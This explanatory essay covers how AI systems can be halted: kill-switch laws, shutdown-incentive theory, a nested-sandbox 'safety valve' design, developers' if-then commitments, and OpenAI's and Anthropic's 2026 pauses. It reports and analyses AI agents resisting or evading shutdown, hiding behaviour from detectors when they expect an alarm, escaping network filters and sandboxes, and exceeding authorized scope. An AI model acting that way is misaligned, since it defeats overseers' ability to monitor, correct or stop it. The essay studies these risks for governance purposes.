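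In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which permitted most of what the June report had shown. That later policy is weak evidence about the June decision, but it suggests that a rule for withdrawing a model should depend on what a bypass lets an attacker do that other tools don't. This is the first criterion on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

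Perez thought the June dispute mainly concerned the last of his four questions, whose knowledge counts. Each question has one answer for an escalator but may have several for an agent, because one company supplies the model, another the cloud computers and a third the tools. Each company has different knowledge and powers, and stopping the agent in one place may leave it running in another.

Perez's finding that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of harmful incidents comes from a public database. Two language models from different developers coded the incidents independently, following instructions that he had fixed in advance. Fixing the instructions guards against adjusting the categories to suit the results. Using two models is weaker protection against error, because both may make the same mistakes. They also read the same reports, so both would miss any stop the reports left out.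 If the reports left out one stop in three, a true figure of 70% would appear as 80%.

The database also can't show how often stops succeed, because a system stopped before it does harm may never become an incident. The 80% therefore describes failures, not dangers in general. Perez's findings about what was missing are even less certain, because the models had to judge whether a stop would have been possible, which is harder than judging whether one took place.

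Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, possibly because a vehicle driving the wrong way is easier to notice than a biased risk score. Perez concludes that existing institutions can stop a system once the harm is visible. They do worse with small harms that add up and with catastrophes that happen too fast for a court or an agency to gather evidence.

Perez recommends filling the gaps he found in current law by requiring a working way to interrupt an agent at each place where it can be halted, emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and access to the evidence needed for a stop. He also wants backup channels and plans to contain the damage in case a stop fails.

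### Switches and triggers in law

A law can require a company to have a switch, or it can also specify when someone must use it. Most of the current provisions and proposals are clearer about the switch:

| Law or bill | Status | Does it require a switch? | Does it set a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties for high-risk systems postponed | Yes | Only "reason to consider" that there is a certain kind of risk |
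| South Korea's informatization act | In force | It provides for an emergency shutdown | A government agency's request |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in November 2026 | Yes | Yes, several |
| US FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | It would give the government a power to suspend development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |

The EU provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a way to halt it safely, and the organization using the system to arrange for people to oversee it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the stop mechanism isn't yet compulsory.

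Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the end of the session. The bill would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

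Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order if unintended conduct by an AI system caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The secretary could also do so if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitor or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first limit access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order, and the government would have no direct means of shutting the system down.

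The trigger of ten deaths is easy to verify, but like a bank's reported capital, it shows the problem late. The trigger based on unintended goals can apply much earlier, but its description could also fit many ordinary faults, such as a customer service system learning to end calls quickly. The decision therefore depends heavily on the secretary's judgment, after consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is too long if the harm takes hours, so in a fast emergency the company's own rule would matter more than the government's.

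The bill might not have covered either of the summer's best-known cases. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test and used a model OpenAI hadn't released. The Fable 5 order concerned people getting round a safeguard, while the triggers that Anadolu Agency lists for the bill concern systems that escape control.

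Other proposals are vaguer about the trigger or don't address it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would ask a standards agency for guidance on identifying and monitoring agents. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reviving an AI safety bill but had not formally introduced it by mid-September.

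A switch at one company also stops only the copies of a model that the company runs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that control may become impossible once a powerful model has spread. They find that most plans for a wider halt depend on technology that isn't ready, such as chips that report their own location.

### Systems that can foresee a stop

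Unlike a boiler, an AI system that pursues a goal and can predict its own shutdown might take that shutdown into account. It can't achieve the goal once it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody built it to value its own survival.

Penalizing the system for interfering with a shutdown doesn't fully solve the problem. A penalty of 1,000 units would deter it from interfering to finish a task worth 100 units, but not one worth 2,000. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so designers would have to rank obeying a stop above every other goal. Perez also cites Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that a system that learns from repeated interruptions may learn to avoid or seek them, and that only some learning methods prevent both.

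In tests, some AI agents have bypassed controls meant to limit or stop them. Perez cautions that the situations were artificial, that the models often suspected a test, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

If a system can anticipate the trigger, a detector's test results may no longer reflect how well it performs. Suppose the harmful sessions in the invented system came from an agent that behaved normally whenever it expected an alarm, and that this cut the share caught from 90% to 10%. The probability that a flagged session was harmful would fall from 0.9% to 0.1%, and the detector would miss 90 harmful sessions in a million instead of 10. The company might see fewer true alarms and conclude that the danger had decreased.

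This is a strong reason to put the means of stopping outside the system, for example in credentials it can't change. The outside control also has to check who is giving the order, since agents have both ignored their owners and obeyed impostors.

### An AI system that wants to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes reversing an AI system's incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown its main goal. Useful work would be a secondary goal, for when the system can't get itself switched off. A weak system would therefore do the work, while a dangerously capable one would switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Conitzer credits earlier papers by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson with similar ideas.

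The design puts one sandbox, or restricted computing environment, inside another, with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system escape to the switch. For example, developers could tell the system about a website that shuts it down after a single visit. If it ever gained unrestricted internet access, it would use that access to switch itself off. To guard against manipulation, the inner sandbox could open when the system solved puzzles about what people think, as long as the puzzles were easier than manipulating the people it talks to.

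An ordinary tripwire has to catch a system that may be trying to avoid it. In Conitzer's design the system wants to set off the trigger, so it has no reason to hide the ability that would do so. He gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous system. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level for which the following are true:

- Any system at or above the lower level can get out of the inner sandbox.
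- Developers will at some point test a system between the two levels, and finish the test before trying a stronger one.
- That system will leave the inner sandbox immediately and press the switch.
- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose ability were a single number, and a system could leave the inner sandbox at 60 and became dangerous at 80. If developers tested systems at 50, 70 and 90, the one at 70 would leave the inner sandbox and switch itself off, and they would never build the one at 90. If they went straight from 50 to 90, they would already have a dangerous system, and safety would depend entirely on its pressing the switch.

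Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and each could fail. The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability, since an ability they overlooked might not open the inner sandbox. The second rules out sudden large improvements. The third requires training to produce exactly the intended goal, which today's methods can't guarantee. A system might finish its other work before shutting down, or make large changes in the world to be sure of staying off. Under some theories of rational choice, it should even help similar systems shut down before it shuts itself down, in the hope that they would do the same for it.

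The last assumption raises a commitment problem of the kind that Kydland and Prescott described. A system that switches itself off earns its developer nothing, so the developer will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Sometimes that would be right, because the ability that opened the sandbox may have been harmless. But a developer who always treated a shutdown as a false positive would gradually remove the protection. Conitzer would have the developer continue only after studying the event and learning something that justified going on.

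A system that worked well for years could also cause harm, because people might come to depend on it before it found a way to switch itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends exits that a system will find either immediately or never. He is less worried that systems will waste effort looking for an exit, because a well-designed system should soon give up and do its work.

Developers could add the design to other safeguards, and it might help even if it missed some dangers. Conitzer notes that nobody can prove in general that adding it would be harmless, because it might shut down a powerful system that would have been good for people.

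## Capability tripwires and AI developers' advance commitments

Stopping a deployed model may come too late if somebody has already used it to do harm. Some AI developers have therefore promised to act earlier, when tests suggest that a new model could do something dangerous. The danger may still be hypothetical at that point, and a false alarm mainly causes delay.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop these promises in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls them if-then commitments, and they work in four steps:

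1. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous without new safeguards.
2. It tests its models for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or developing it further, until they are.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that the tripwire might be a model that gives a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a chance of success above 10%. The developer could release such a model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting this advice. It would also have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from terrorists, because anyone with the weights can undo the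 model's training to refuse. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development earlier, at the first signs that a model was getting close to the tripwire.

People who disagree about how soon such models will exist can accept the same commitment, because those who think the danger is remote expect to pay for little more than the tests. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, adds that companies hire more security and safety staff once their leaders see that this work could delay a new model. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By early 2025, up to 20 companies had agreed to write policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among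 the features these policies share.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes tripwires only for abilities that create a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems plausible. Two of his six candidates concern weapons of mass destruction, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

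### The capability test as an alarm

Nobody can test Karnofsky's example directly, because that would involve novices releasing a real weapon. His primer describes several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless organism, some with the model's help and some without. Human experts could stand in for the model in a chat channel, which would show where novices most need advice. The cheapest and most common test is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

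An inexpensive test is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it probably lacks the capability, but a model that passes may lack it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the capability. A capable model passes the test 90% of the time, and an incapable one passes 20% of the time. The probability that the model is capable is then 33% if it passes and 1.4% if it fails.

A capable model may fail a capability test because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, and an incapable one may pass because it memorized similar problems in training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

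As models improve, more of them pass the easy tests, so those tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Painter said in 2025 that it was already getting harder to argue that a model lacked a dangerous ability. METR had written AI research tasks that occupy a skilled person for eight hours, and models did roughly as well on them as people did in their first two hours.

Karnofsky's answer is the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For instance, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Suppose a capable model passes this test 80% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time, independently of the first test. If a model has already passed the first test, the probability that it is capable rises from 33% to 89% if it passes the limit eval and falls to 9.5% if it fails. A limit eval is slow and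 expensive, so it is best reserved for models that pass the first test. OpenAI's framework similarly starts with automated tests, followed by a "deep dive" by experts when the company's safety advisers want more evidence.

### Early-warning margins and "cannot rule out"

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until a model reaches the tripwire to start building them will have to delay the model. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with the commitment taking effect when tests suggest the capability is near.

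The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve. Suppose ability rises by 5 points a month and becomes dangerous at 100. The developer tests every two months and needs four months to build safeguards. Models may cross the trigger just after a test, so the trigger has to be six months' progress below the danger point, at 70. If the test can also understate ability by 10 points, the trigger should be 60. If progress then doubles to 10 points a month, the worst case leaves one month for four months' work, and the developer would have to delay for the other three. With a larger buffer, the developer may pay for safeguards long before any model needs them.

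A developer must also decide what to do when it is unclear whether a model has the capability. It could act only after showing that the model has it, or act unless it has shown that the model doesn't. The second approach, the "cannot rule out" standard, shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to go ahead.

Suppose the first standard requires safeguards only if the probability that the model is capable is at least 90%, while the second requires them unless that probability is below 1%. The model would then need safeguards only under the second standard, whether it passed the test (33%) or failed it (1.4%). If the initial probability had been 5% instead of 10%, failing the test would have lowered it to 0.65%, and the model would have needed no safeguards under either standard.

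Karnofsky concedes that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out a capability completely. The standard therefore needs a limit on acceptable doubt, or it will apply to every model. By the break-even formula, a 1% limit makes sense only if the safeguards avert at least 99 times as much harm as a wrongful delay causes.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the company must have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. The company must have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

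OpenAI has twice acted before the evidence was complete. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning about the High level, and two months later OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of testing a model called Astra, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for that model. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent.

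On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave firmer evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent vulnerabilities, and during that test Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In other tests, experts had it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

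These examples cover only a few systems, while the definition refers to "many", so the conclusion still took some judgment. The framework allows for this by basing such decisions on all the available evidence as well as on test scores. If OpenAI had waited for the fuller results, Astra's development would have continued for another 25 days under the old security rules. The early alarm was correct by the company's own assessment, but one correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms will be false.

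Acting early was also easier because the response was mild. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI tightened its requirements on the day it announced its doubts, and let any Astra work that met them continue. This satisfied the rule only if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. Its safety advisory group makes recommendations, its leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on September 3, two days after calling it Critical.

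### What a wrongful delay costs

Suppose delaying a model costs $2 billion, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards carries a 10% chance of $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. Delay is worthwhile if the model is more than 20% likely to be dangerous, so the developer should delay a model with a 33% probability of being dangerous but not one with a 1.4% probability.

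The calculation changes if the developer pays for the whole delay but only a tenth of the damage. Its expected loss from releasing a dangerous model is then $1 billion, so it would never choose the delay, even if it were certain of the danger. The people who would suffer the rest of the damage have no say in interpreting the test. This is a better reason for a commitment than any suspicion that developers are reckless.

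OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026 held up its own researchers. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that they couldn't proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

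Safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and pause or stop it, including work unrelated to security. Such limits hurt people who defend computer systems most. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so flaws that others might have found with it stay unfixed longer.

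The same rule can also burden some developers much more than others. Painter describes a company of 30 people that might have to stop all its research and assign everyone to security to meet the requirements. But not all the money spent on a false alarm is wasted, because the next model may need the same protections.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its safety procedures.

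Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now thinks some of its commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. It therefore turned some of the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

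GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains sections on a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. The company gave up a promise about future models, which mattered only if Anthropic might one day have had to keep it. The worry about falling behind suggests that the company thought this was a real possibility.

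Critics were more concerned with the value of the old text than with the new one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that safety pledges from any AI developer are worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to the post, Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee admitted that people easily got the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times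 that the policy was binding.

Both accounts can be true. The written policy allowed Anthropic to withdraw from its commitments, but employees described it as if it did not. Outsiders who relied on that description had a weaker guarantee than they thought, while Anthropic enjoyed the reputation of having made a binding promise. The loss of trust that thezvi describes is the penalty for withdrawing, and it was too small to deter the company.

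Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Many of the changes may be small corrections, but anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy has to check each new version for anything that was removed.

### Rules and managers' choices in OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026:

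| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Did an earlier rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use internet tools | The break-in at Hugging Face | No capability threshold did |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security | Doubt about the Critical level | Yes, though managers set the details |
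| August | Paused some training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until August 28 | Both of the above | Partly |
| September | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent that reached an outside chatbot during training | No capability threshold did |
| September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Partly |

The August 7 pause is the clearest case of a rule being applied. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and the framework does require extra safeguards even for a model that the company only forecasts will become Critical.

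OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is harder to classify. It affected the latest models that the company meant to release. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, chief executive Sam Altman linked the pause to a commitment to step in when abilities outpace safety work. But the framework doesn't specify a two-week pause or which training runs should stop, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

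By September a newer rule was also in force. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the most serious alerts from OpenAI's monitors go to its safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is the "cannot rule out" standard applied to a single training run. Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped that run. The August procedure could explain why it stopped the run. OpenAI also paused all the other work on its most capable models, which went much further and was apparently a decision by managers.

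Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a High or Critical model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it lists a model acting against its instructions as one of the risks. However, it sets no pass mark, so managers had to decide how much deviation to accept.

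These decisions show that OpenAI will accept delays, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the September pause hurt it competitively. But the decisions are a weak test of its commitments, because caution was partly in its own interest. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident would have damaged the company as well as the public. A commitment matters most when a test result is alarming, nothing has yet gone wrong and a release would be profitable.

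Anthropic's actions in the autumn also suggest that a developer's pledges can be a poor guide to what it will do. The company had already dropped its promise to pause when, according to InfoCom, it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident.

### Competitors who do not stop

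A developer that pauses alone loses business, and the danger remains if its competitors carry on. Suppose two developers each have to decide whether to pause. The risk of a catastrophe is an expected loss to each of 12 units if neither pauses, 9 if one does and 3 if both do. A pause costs a developer 10 units in lost business if it pauses alone and 2 if both pause. A developer that continues alone gains 5. The total losses to one developer are:

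| | The other continues | The other pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It continues | 12 | 4 |
| It pauses | 19 | 5 |

Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. A penalty of just over 1 unit for breaking a pledge is enough to make pausing the better choice if the other developer pauses, but the penalty has to be more than 7 units if the other continues. A pledge to pause only if others do is therefore much easier to keep than an unconditional one like Anthropic's original promise.

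A conditional pledge can also fail without anybody breaking it, because if each developer waits for the other to pause, both will continue. The pledge also requires each developer to know what the other is doing. OpenAI complained that it made its decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

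In the table, a lone pause still reduces the risk from 12 to 9. Anthropic goes further by claiming that falling behind would be bad for safety. If it is more careful than its competitors and can influence them only while it is at the front, its pause might indeed increase the risk. But every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, so if it were accepted as a general excuse, no developer would be bound by its commitments.

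Karnofsky's 2024 primer suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful competitor is about to overtake it. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also announce the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Painter proposes that a developer that continues in such an emergency should warn the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and tell its staff and the public that the danger is now real. Conditions like these make it harder to abandon a commitment, but the developer still judges whether it has met them.

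The developer can also rewrite the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising its framework, eleven days after the company had said Astra might be Critical. The timing is suspicious, but OpenAI had said in the 2025 framework that it expected to revise the document before any model became Critical, and the changes it described would add monitoring and security. If Astra was already Critical in August, however, the revision was late by that schedule.

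Governments enforce only part of these policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company complies with laws, including the EU AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to hold back companies that see large commercial opportunities. He regards these commitments as prototypes for regulation.

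### Flexibility and moving thresholds

The best argument for flexible commitments is that nobody knows enough to write good rigid ones. Karnofsky thinks many of today's tests and safeguards may look misguided in another year or two, and that the worst risks may be ones nobody has thought of. OpenAI's pauses support his view, because its response to the July break-in and its broad pause in September both followed events that no capability threshold described. A company that did only what its thresholds required would not have paused.

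Managers may see new dangers that the rule didn't anticipate, which is a reason to let them pause more often than it requires, but not less often. A policy can do this by treating the commitment as a minimum, like a minimum saving rule for people who expect to be tempted to spend. Managers could then add a pause whenever they saw a new danger, but would need outside approval to skip one that the policy required. A bad threshold would still cause some unwarranted delays, and getting approval to correct it would take time.

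Some critics think that developers have already moved their thresholds too far. They propose retroactive commitments, under which developers would act as if they had made if-then commitments several years ago and now had to keep them. Someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. The critics say that models have since done such things, or come close, without the reaction people in 2020 would have expected. They want a pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. They think apparent danger is enough to justify a pause, even if it is unclear whether a model has crossed the line.

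The argument identifies a weakness, since no model will cross a threshold that developers keep redefining as models approach it. But nobody knows what a careful author would have written in 2020, so people today can choose whichever hypothetical commitment suits them. Research since then might also justify a different threshold. And a pause that ends only when safety researchers agree may never end. A more practical version would compare each new policy with the versions developers published, and require a public reason for every trigger that has become harder to reach.

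### Outside evaluators and joint triggers

The developer runs the test that could cause a delay, and it would lose money from that delay. Karnofsky thinks these commitments will probably need qualified outside auditors and regulation to succeed. Painter wants outside researchers to examine whether a test really shows that a model lacks an ability, because publishing detailed results achieves little if no expert reads them.

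An outside evaluator adds most by running a different test. In the earlier example, a model that failed the developer's cheap capability test still had a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1% limit. If it also failed an independent test of the same quality, that chance would drop to 0.17%. An auditor who only rereads the developer's results can catch mistakes and dishonesty but can't correct for a poor test. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organizations test Astra.

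On December 1, 2026, InfoCom reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed joint triggers in the form of shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. For the first limit, they would have to show that they can monitor what their models do. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* explains that one purpose is to keep careful companies from falling behind their competitors commercially.

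OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity takes little computation, but it is a doubtful trigger. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from reasoning in steps. A developer near a limit could therefore make its model more capable by other means without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

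The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. A few hours before it appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. A law could sustain a joint pause by penalizing developers who break it, and in the two-developer example a small penalty could be enough. But whoever imposed the penalty would first need a reliable way to tell which developers had stopped.
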